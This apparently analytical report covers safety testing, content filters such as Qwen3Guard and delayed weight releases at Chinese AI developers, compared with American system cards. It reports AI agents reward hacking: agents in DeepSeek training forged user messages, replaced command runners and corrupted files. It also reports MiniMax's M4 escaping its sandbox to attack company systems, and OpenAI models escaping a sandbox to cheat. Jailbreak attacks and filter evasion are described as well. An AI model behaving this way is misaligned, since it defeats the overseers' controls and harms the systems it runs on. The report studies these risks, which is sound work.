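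A single percentage for 2021 to 2026 may hide recent improvement. Few developers anywhere published detailed safety results in 2021, and several of the nine companies did not yet exist. The count also ends before MiniMax described M4's dangerous abilities and DeepSeek published its policy.

### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek published the fullest early set of safety test results in September 2025, in a *Nature* paper on its reasoning model R1. The paper's supplementary material includes a safety report comparing R1 with American models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. By then, R1's weights had been public for almost eight months.

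DeepSeek tested the model both with and without the "risk control system" from its hosted service. That system checks a user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, another DeepSeek model, V3, reviews the conversation, and the service withdraws the answer if V3 judges it unsafe. Only the results without this system apply to downloaded copies.

The tests covered four main areas:

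- Six public benchmarks measured bias, responses to harmful requests and unnecessary refusals of harmless ones.
- DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 questions covered discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics, divided into 28 subcategories.
- A multilingual test measured safety in 50 languages.
- A jailbreak test combined DeepSeek's own questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

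The table gives the main results, rounded to whole percentages. Higher is better in every row except the last, where lower is better.

| Test | R1 with risk control | R1 without it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety score on six public benchmarks | 95% | 86% | 95% | 92% |
| HarmBench, one of the six | 89% | 35% | 83% | 73% |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 86% | 74% | 88% | 75% |
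| Unsafe answers under jailbreak attack | 4% | 86% | 26% | 30% |

With risk control, R1 performed about as well as the American models. Without it, R1's average score on the public benchmarks fell by only nine points, but that average obscures a 54-point drop on HarmBench, which accounted for the whole decline. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons and copyright violation, and it was the downloaded model's weakest area.

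Without its risk control filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 25% of DeepSeek's questions when they were asked plainly and 86% when a jailbreak prompt was added. With the filters, it gave far fewer unsafe answers, mainly because the system refused 87% of the jailbreak requests.

DeepSeek had to test the American models as hosted services, which may have had their own filters, whereas it could switch R1's filters off. This makes the downloaded R1 look worse as a trained model than it might in a fairer test. The results are still a reasonable comparison of what users get.

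DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety without risk control was moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and that risk control raised it to a superior level. The results in 50 languages support the comparison with GPT-4o, but in the jailbreak tests R1 without risk control gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing figures that weaken its summary. It advised people who run R1 themselves to add similar controls.

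All these tests measured what R1 would output. The paper warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that its stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable, and that people could retrain the public weights to remove the model's protections. DeepSeek did not report testing the danger from either jailbreaking or retraining. To measure the danger from jailbreaking, experts would have to judge whether R1's plans were more useful than what a person could already find. To measure the danger from retraining, DeepSeek would have to retrain the model to comply with harmful requests and test it again.

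### Refusal tests from Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot

Other Chinese developers had published narrower tests. For its 2024 report on Qwen2, Alibaba tested the model with harmful prompts in several languages on crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. The largest Qwen2 model gave harmful answers to about 23% of the pornography prompts, roughly the same as GPT-4, and to a much smaller share of the prompts in the other three categories. Alibaba's May 2025 report on the stronger Qwen3 had no comparable table. Its "alignment" tests measured instruction following and writing quality rather than safety.

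In 2025, Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mental health, illegal activity and bias. The model scored about 90% overall and 77% on unfairness and bias. SafetyBench measures whether a model can recognise the safe answer. A model that correctly answers a question about hacking a neighbour's wi-fi might still write the code to do it when a user asks.

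Moonshot's test of Kimi K2, published in July 2025, more closely resembled real attacks. The company used Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming tool, to test K2 and three other Chinese models. K2 handled about 98% of plainly worded harmful requests safely. Its score dropped to about 65% against Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and becomes more dangerous over several turns. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about 86% against the same attack.

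Moonshot's criminal category included chemical and biological weapons, so K2 was tested on one of the gravest risks. But the tool recorded only whether the model gave a harmful answer, not whether the answer would have worked. Two models could each refuse 95% of questions about growing a pathogen, but one would be far more dangerous if its remaining answers solved problems a novice could not, while the other's were useless.

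These reports let readers compare some models on some behaviours, but each company chose its own test. Zhipu's 90% on multiple-choice questions and Moonshot's 65% against a persistent attacker therefore don't show which model is safer. Alibaba reports the proportion of answers that were harmful, so lower is better. A shared set of tests would make later reports much more useful and make it harder for a company to choose the test on which its model looks best.

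### Published results for the flagships of 2026

Zhipu's results for GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation of any document in the SemiAnalysis count. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that they measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
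|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, on vulnerabilities in real software | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, on developing working exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

In CyberGym, a model reads a description of a known flaw and tries to produce an input that triggers it. GLM-5.3 did slightly better at this than Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, completing just over half as many ExploitGym tasks. An attacker using GLM-5.3 might therefore be able to find a way into a system but need more skill, or more attempts, to exploit it.

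Zhipu also reported the model family's results outside benchmarks, in a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including components of the Linux kernel. More than 1,000 were critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a ledger is good evidence of ability because each project's maintainers can confirm whether a flaw is real. It is also evidence of a benefit, since they can then fix the flaw.

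A developer can use the same scores to advertise a model or to warn people about it. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym shows that the model would be a useful tool for a security company. For the score to serve as a safety result, Zhipu would also have to explain what score would have been too high and how the model would perform for an attacker with better tools. Zhipu did treat the scores as a reason for caution by asking vetted security partners to evaluate the model for two weeks before releasing the weights.

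Zhipu said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities were emergent and developed during post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. If so, tests early in training would have missed much of the risk. Developers need to test the finished model and retest it after any further training.

Zhipu's published scores do not cover most other severe risks, such as GLM-5.3 helping someone make a biological weapon, manipulating people on a large scale or resisting shutdown. Hacking is easier to test automatically than these risks because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. A biological test needs specialists to judge the answers, and few developers would want to publish the details.

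In December 2026, MiniMax described more alarming abilities in M4 but gave fewer ways to check them. Ma reports that, in benchmark tests and training, the model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known break. It found and repaired serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined several vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in), gain greater privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company then strengthened its defences.

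These findings cover dangerous capabilities, and publishing them is a clear improvement on listing refusal rates. But MiniMax described them in words, without scores. The precautions needed depend on whether an escape succeeds once in 1,000 attempts or half the time, and on whether MiniMax's engineers guided an attack or the model planned it alone.

What the result shows also depends on whether anyone told M4 to attack. If MiniMax's testers instructed it to break into the company's systems, the result shows what a malicious user might achieve. If the model did it to finish another task or get a higher reward in training, the result is evidence about loss of control. TC260 warns about this second kind of behaviour in its latest framework. MiniMax could disclose which happened without telling attackers anything useful about the flaws.

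DeepSeek's technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes tests of the model's ordinary abilities in detail. Its appendix compares two ways for V4-Pro to search the web on 196 easy factual questions. It also compares the model's Chinese writing with that of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, using 527 reports and smaller samples of other kinds of text. A similar table for cyberattack or biological risk, with sensitive details removed, would help readers judge whether publishing the weights was reasonable. SemiAnalysis found that neither V4-Pro nor any other Chinese frontier model released by mid-September came with tests of the three main severe risks.

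That finding also applies to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July. Kimi K3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came out after the cutoff. Both companies described steps to limit the models' skill at cyberattack, but the descriptions don't show whether the steps worked. Alibaba could test this by comparing Qwen4-Max with a version trained with the attack data it removed. If the two scored about the same, the removal would have achieved little. Alibaba could at least publish Qwen4-Max's scores on the tests that Zhipu used.

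### How American system cards differ

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, is a good comparison for DeepSeek's report on R1 because the two appeared within about six weeks of each other. Both report how the models responded to harmful requests and jailbreaks. OpenAI's card also examines what GPT-5 could do in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, the three areas that OpenAI's safety framework covers.

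Pattern Labs, an outside company, tested GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks with challenges at three levels of difficulty. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Unlike a refusal rate, these results show roughly how difficult a challenge the model could solve.

The biological results were less certain. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for the "high" level. It still treated the model as having reached that level and applied the corresponding safeguards. Readers can see how the evidence, the threshold and the safeguards are related, even if they disagree with the decision. DeepSeek's R1 report has no threshold, so even its worst result, 86% unsafe answers under attack, has no stated consequence for the release.

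OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, also from August 2025, is a closer match for the models that most Chinese developers release. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible at biological harm and cyberattack, to simulate what a well-funded attacker might do after downloading it. OpenAI found that even the retrained version stayed below the company's "high" level and added little to the biological capabilities already available from other open models, including DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

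This kind of test addresses the danger that DeepSeek acknowledged in *Nature* but did not measure. It requires specialist staff and a lot of computing power, which Chinese companies with limited supplies of advanced chips may prefer to use for their next model. Alibaba and ByteDance are large enough that cost is a weak excuse for not testing. Smaller companies could have a shared laboratory or an outside evaluator do the retraining.

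American system cards also have weaknesses. The developer usually chooses the tests, and readers often cannot repeat them on a closed model. Outside evaluators do not control what appears in the card. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator agreed on excerpts for some tests of its models, but OpenAI made the final decision about what it published. Evaluators who worked under confidentiality agreements before a release also needed OpenAI's approval to publish their own findings. METR published a full report, so readers could compare its account with OpenAI's.

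## Safety training and filters in Chinese models and services

A developer can try to prevent harm by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening prompts and answers with a separate program, and watching accounts for signs of misuse. Only the first two affect downloaded copies of the model. Chinese developers have published much more about their filters than about how they monitor accounts.

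### From training data to user accounts

Filtering attack programs out of a model's training data also makes the model worse at recognising them, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model with strong general software skills may still infer part of what the developer removed.

In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer trains the model to imitate good responses to harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a scoring program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A model rewarded only for safety can learn to refuse everything, so the developer has to reward helpfulness too.

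Separate screening, which DeepSeek used for R1 and Zhipu for GLM-5.3, can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model.

The purpose of account monitoring is to find patterns that no single message reveals. Someone planning a cyberattack might spread 30 questions over a week, each looking harmless enough to pass a filter. Chinese rules require providers to restrict customers who use a service illegally, but the companies have said little publicly about how they find such customers or how many accounts they close.

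Filters also block legitimate work. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, the American AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in with American frontier models, but their guardrails could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. The company instead ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

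### Moonshot's limits on cyberattack skills

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. It had removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, according to a summary of Reuters' coverage by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The company wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while preserving its general programming skills.

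On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The restricted model still outperformed Moonshot's previous model, so an attacker who switched to K3.1 Pro would get a better tool.

Moonshot curbed the new Kimi model's hacking ability in training, so the restriction should affect API customers as much as people who download the weights. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). It is unclear whether Moonshot offers the unrestricted version to anyone, such as security companies.

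Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. Like DeepSeek's risk tiers, this goal depends on what other developers have already released. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI. The proposal may have influenced how Moonshot presented the restrictions, but the company must have started working on them before the proposal, since it had to train the model without the data.

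The two scores do not measure how easily someone could restore the missing skills by training the downloaded model on public hacking material. Moonshot could find out by training K3.1 Pro on such material and repeating the test.

### How Qwen3Guard works

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a family of classifiers that Alibaba's Qwen team built as safety filters. The classifiers have 0.6 billion, 4 billion or 8 billion parameters and cover 119 languages and dialects. Their licence allows other companies to use them commercially.

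Qwen3Guard classifies material as safe, unsafe or controversial. Material is controversial if its harm depends on the context or on a service's rules. Operators treat controversial material as unsafe in strict mode, which might suit a homework app for children, and as safe in loose mode.

The classifier also assigns unsafe material to one of eight categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics or copyright violation. A ninth category, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks. Instructions for making weapons fall under violence, and hacking falls under non-violent crime. The categories don't distinguish biological weapons from firearms, so a developer that wanted much stricter rules for biological weapons would have to add its own.

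Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. The whole-answer version reads a prompt or a finished answer, then outputs a safety rating, the category of any unsafe content and, for an answer, whether the chatbot refused. But most chatbots display text as they generate it, so a user may read a dangerous answer before the rating arrives.

The word-by-word version checks the prompt and then each token (a word or part of a word) as the chatbot produces it. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so one odd word does not interrupt a harmless reply. The service can cut off a flagged answer.

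To train the whole-answer version, the Qwen team collected 1.19 million examples, about 27% in Chinese and 22% in English. Some came in matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as suspicious. The team used models without safety training to produce harmful answers, because models with it rarely write them. It labelled most of the examples by a vote among other Qwen models, and checked this method against a smaller human-labelled set.

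To assign the controversial label, the team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. Each pair then judged the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two classifiers disagreed.

The word-by-word version also had to learn where an answer becomes harmful, so the team cut harmful answers off at successive tokens and had several models continue them. The team then marked the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point unsafe.

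### What the benchmark scores show

Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the filter flags. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts but also flags 20 harmless ones, its precision is 82%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 score is about 86.

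The table compares the 8-billion-parameter whole-answer version with the best of seven other filters in each group of tests. The report's averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. The strict-mode averages, calculated from the same scores, show what an operator would get from using strict mode throughout.

| Tests | Qwen3Guard, better mode each time | Qwen3Guard, strict mode throughout | Best other filter |
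|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 83.6 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Qwen3Guard loses its lead in classifying English prompts when it is limited to one mode. Its lead in classifying answers is more robust, which matters because a harmless-looking prompt can produce a harmful answer.

Qwen3Guard's large lead on Chinese prompts comes from one test, Alibaba's own set of politically sensitive material. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on those prompts in strict mode, while the best other filter scored 48.3. On the other two Chinese prompt tests, both filters average about 78. The report defines political harm as spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, history or public figures. This definition may be broader than it sounds, because a company subject to Chinese content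 rules has strong reasons to treat the official account as the true one.

The word-by-word version scored about two points lower on average. In 86% of 813 harmful answers, it first flagged harm in the sentence where human reviewers thought the harm began. It was slower with chain-of-thought text, where it detected harm within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases. By then a user could have read several sentences, unless the service held the text back.

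Zhao and colleagues warn that people may get past Qwen3Guard by rewording or disguising a request, and that the filter may treat some cultures' ordinary speech unfairly. They call it a ready-made tool rather than a complete solution. *PGuard* (November 2026) still used both versions of Qwen3Guard as baselines for a new filter.

### Using the filter to train a model

A filter can also supply the reward in refusal training. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard this way to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The team rewarded one version only for safe answers. For another, it combined a helpfulness score with penalties for unsafe answers and refusals. Two other models judged the results, because Qwen3Guard had helped train the versions being tested. These are the results with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off.

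| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers, judged by WildGuard | Safe answers, judged by a larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Combined reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The model rewarded only for safety refused almost everything, while the one trained with the combined reward learned to give safe answers without refusing. When a user asked how to stage a grandmother's fatal fall, supposedly for a thriller, it discussed motive and suspense but left out the method. With reasoning turned on, training lowered the model's score on a graduate-level science test from 55.9% to 51.2%. The two judges' safety scores for the final model differed by almost 12 points, so a developer could make its safety training look better by choosing a lenient judge.

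### Cheating by DeepSeek's agents

Text filters are less useful for agents, which can do harm through commands that look ordinary. DeepSeek has published unusually concrete evidence of this from its own training. The evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing the task as intended. For example, an agent told to fix a program might find the published fix online and copy it. The copied fix passes the automatic tests, so the agent is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again.

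*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform on which DeepSeek trains its agents. The agents searched system logs for leftover answers and sent forged messages that appeared to come from the user. Some tried to get around checks by replacing the program that runs their commands. Others scanned the network for copies of code repositories, or installed newer versions of software that might already contain the solution.

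When DeepSeek restricted access to its files, one agent tried to read a protected file under another name by using an obscure operation that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other damage was accidental. In one security exercise, an agent crashed the underlying system by running attack commands on its own container instead of a separate target.

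DeepSeek responded by tightening the sandboxes. Agents now cannot read certain logs or use internal communication channels, even with administrator rights, and each task has a list of permitted network connections. Before other agents attempt a task, DeepSeek deletes any data left behind by the agents that built it. If an agent crashes its environment, the attempt counts as a failure and the training system receives a "repercussion" signal, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

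Most of these controls remove opportunities to cheat but may do little about a model's inclination to look for them. That inclination could reappear when a customer runs the model with weaker controls. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that no single mechanism is enough. Their experiments measure the platform's speed and efficiency, not how much the controls reduce cheating.

Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, works on the inclination as well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training examples in which the model's reasoning contains an error followed by an explicit correction. Xiaomi also has a separate "hack agent" attack the training tasks, and fixes them until the agent finds no more exploits. This works only if the hack agent is at least as good at finding exploits as the model being trained.

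American developers have the same problem. Uren reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This was the break-in that Hugging Face later analysed with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's incidents were smaller, but an agent that bypasses access controls to finish its task is a mild case of the loss of control that DeepSeek's December policy covers.

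### Distillation and lost safeguards

Chinese models may also get part of their behaviour from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models, whose terms restrict using them to build competitors.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to *China AI Daily Brief* (Hemisphere Watcher, 2026), which summarized a TechCrunch report. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

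Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that month, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is standard, but their defense does not address the charge of fraudulent accounts. Some Americans also doubt that distillation explains much of the Chinese companies' progress. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think it could account for Kimi K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

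Anthropic has also argued that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is certainly true of filters and account monitoring, though a model can learn refusals from examples. But according to Anthropic, Moonshot's exchanges focused on skills such as programming and using a computer, and such conversations contain few refusals. A developer can also delete refusals before training.

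There is some evidence that distillation weakens refusals. In January 2025 DeepSeek released smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it had started from. However, R1's own refusals were weak, so this does not show what happens when a model is trained on Claude's outputs.

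Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-4B, which it had distilled from larger Qwen models, suggests that developers can restore much of the safety lost in distillation. Additional training on several thousand prompts raised the model's share of safe answers from 65% to 98%, according to one judge. If a finished Chinese model refuses too little, distillation may be part of the cause, but its developer could have added more safety training. Outsiders cannot tell how much a Chinese flagship model inherited from an American model without seeing the developer's training data.

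### Who does the work

By October 2026 ByteDance had formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode. It has the same rank as Seed, which builds ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, heads the department.

The department grew out of a data team from 2023. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data and sets quality standards for it. This work could include removing dangerous material, but none of the reported tasks involves red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations or deciding whether to release a model. The word "safety" in the department's name is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance has expanded its work on frontier risks.

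Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3Guard. The Qwen3Guard report lists ten core contributors and 33 others but does not describe any role for the company's security staff. *PGuard* also tests YuFeng-XGuard, a filter that appears to come from a different group at Alibaba. Plausibly, the Qwen team trains models and builds general tools while security staff run the filters on live services, but the Qwen3Guard report does not confirm this, or whether Alibaba's own chatbot uses Qwen3Guard.

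| Company | What is known about the people responsible | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Data and safety department under Wang Yinglei | Number of staff; any work on frontier risks |
| Alibaba | Qwen team built Qwen3Guard | Security team's role; which filters protect live services |
| DeepSeek | Safety staff sit on the ethics committee; the sandbox platform's developers work on reward hacking | Size of the safety team |
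| Zhipu | Three contributors to the November framework for open weights | Whether they belong to a dedicated safety team |
| Moonshot and MiniMax | Both companies have described restrictions on their models | Names and size of any safety teams |

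## Decisions to delay or limit the release of a model

Between July and December 2026, three Chinese developers launched a flagship model as a hosted service but withheld its weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 after 11 days, Zhipu waited about as long with GLM-5.3, and MiniMax had not yet published the weights of M4 in early December. During the delay, a developer can test the model, warn software makers and still decide not to release the weights. It can also make money, because anyone who wants to use the model early has to pay the developer for access. Only Zhipu and MiniMax are known to have given safety as a reason for the delay.

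### Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The model was immediately available to subscribers to its coding plan, for as little as $18 a month, and API access followed. Selected security partners were to evaluate the model in controlled settings. Zhipu promised to publish the complete weights in about two weeks, after finishing "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations", according to a company statement quoted by Interconnects. Until then, it reserved the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

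Zhipu writes in its model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, triggering known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench, developing exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 76.5% |
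| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 | 216 |

GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than its predecessor at triggering flaws, but far better at turning them into attacks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu wanted a model that could discover flaws and got one that could also exploit them. Zhipu had less reason to be surprised than its wording suggests, because a company that rewards a model for finding flaws should expect it to get better at exploiting them. Axios reported that Zhipu had specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks.

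Zhipu tested its model itself, and the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores each come from a single run. In *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), the Italian technology company noze notes that the American scores on ExploitGym seem to come from another source. It also found that Zhipu adjusted the "two hours" for each model's output speed, so they are not clock time. These details affect the comparison with rivals more than with GLM-5.2.

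### The register of software flaws

The 2,436 vulnerabilities in Zhipu's public register are weaker evidence of the model's skill than they first appear. As of 18 August, Zhipu had published details of only 53, and the other 2,383 were still under embargo, according to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026). Clouditera Security, a security firm, had submitted 1,364 of the findings (56%), and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted another 537. The total therefore reflects the work of several organisations, and outsiders cannot tell how much the model could have done alone.

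Finding real flaws takes a lot of human checking. In the CyberGym study, AI agents searching for new vulnerabilities produced 759 crashes. People examined the crashes and found nine distinct, previously unknown flaws.

Repairs take even longer. Anthropic (2026) keeps a similar register for its Claude models, and by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers. To its knowledge, they had patched 629 (about 12%). Zhipu's two-week delay gave defenders a head start, but it was probably too short for them to fix most of the flaws the model could find.

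### What the review changed

Zhipu published the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of its own deadline, according to noze. If that date is right, the review lasted at most 11 days.

Very little is known about the review. Zhipu said it would test and strengthen its safety and security controls with outside partners. It does not appear to have published the results or named the partners or the people who approved the release. The model card that came with the weights describes the benchmark tests in detail but includes nothing from the review, and there is no evidence that the review covered risks other than cyberattack.

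The card's scores on CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are identical to those Zhipu announced on 14 August. Either the company did not repeat the tests on the final weights, or any changes to the weights did not affect the scores. In both cases, there is no sign that the review made the downloadable model worse at hacking. Zhipu may have trained it to refuse more requests, but users can undo that training, and the company acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

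Zhipu added a condition to the GLM-5.3 licence for companies that sell access to hosted models. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a Zhipu security review before using the model commercially. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The condition could help if it led the largest cloud companies to add good filters, but it does not apply to a small hosting company with no filters, and criminals would ignore it. It also gives Zhipu some power over the companies best able to undercut its service, so the motive may be partly commercial.

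A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, seems not to have been delayed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Zhipu had released Flash's weights but not yet the larger model's. By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as GLM-5.3, and its MIT licence has no security condition. Flash may be much less capable at hacking, but Zhipu's published cyber scores are for the larger model. If the two models are similarly capable at hacking, the delay provided very little protection.

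### Kimi K3's 11 days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to Cheung and Wang (2026) in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. If noze's date for GLM-5.3 is right, that model's developer also waited 11 days between launching it and uploading the weights.

Moonshot's gap was most likely a matter of scheduling. The company set the date in advance and kept to it, and it is not known to have made the release depend on any test result. eWeek reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI called Zhipu's safety delay a first for a Chinese lab, which implies that Moonshot had not given safety as a reason three weeks earlier.

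The delay in publishing K3's weights may have simpler explanations. Moonshot launched the model the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, where it had a booth for K3, and may have wanted the publicity before the weights were ready. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot also seeks a share of revenue from other companies that host its models, and those agreements take time to arrange.

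British and American government evaluators were able to run some cyber tests before the weights were due, but Moonshot had already promised to release the weights. Such tests can act as a control only if the developer is willing to miss its deadline.

Zhipu can announce a model before releasing its weights even when it has stated no safety concern. The company declared GLM-5.2 "fully open" on 13 June, when no weights were online, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Interconnects dates the model's release to 22 June. If the weights appeared then, the wait was nine days, and the GLM-5.3 review added two to five days to Zhipu's normal timetable.

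### The abilities MiniMax held back

MiniMax went further with M4 in December. It delayed releasing the weights, weakened the public version, and limited the more dangerous abilities to a small group of users.

The cryptographic result caused the most concern. MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model broke several algorithms that their designers had submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, as candidates for future standards (AIAIAI.FYI, *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns*, 2026). Many candidates never come into use, and breaking one does not expose anyone's bank account, but a model that can do it might also find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on.

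It is unclear which model broke the ciphers. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes the breaks to MIM, a separate system that MiniMax keeps in-house and makes available only to vetted researchers. Ma, writing in the state-run Global Times, attributes them to M4 itself. Both accounts could be right if MIM is a version of M4 with its full abilities. The difference matters for the release of the weights because MiniMax can keep a separate model private, but if the public M4 is a weakened copy of MIM, someone who downloads it may be able to restore some of the abilities MiniMax removed.

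MiniMax offers the restricted abilities only to a few Chinese research institutions that it can identify and hold responsible, which is a reasonable precaution. But a foreign university could be just as trustworthy, and many of the people who design and maintain the world's encryption work outside China. Whether the arrangement makes those people safer depends on whether MiniMax tells them which encryption it has broken.

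The reason for the delay is also less clear than the headlines suggest. AIAIAI.FYI links it to the encryption findings, but MiniMax's launch plan was to publish the weights some weeks later, much as Moonshot had done. MiniMax also has a commercial reason to wait. M4 is a very large model, which the company described as a product of limited computing power, and a period without competing hosts would help MiniMax recover the cost.

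### Restricted releases in the United States

The closest Western comparison is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and some warned that it might make bioweapons easier to develop. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Anthropic restricted it to selected American organisations. These organisations used it to strengthen their defences, and Anthropic later released a less capable version to the public.

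| Model | First access | Later access | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Selected American organisations, April | Weakened version for the public; registration for the strongest | Lasting; no public weights |
| Kimi K3 | Paying users, 16 July | Public weights, 27 July | None at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Subscribers and security partners, 14 August | Public weights, late August | Ended with the release, apart from the licence condition |
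| MiniMax M4 | Users of a weakened hosted version, 3 December | Weights planned | Full abilities only for selected Chinese institutions |

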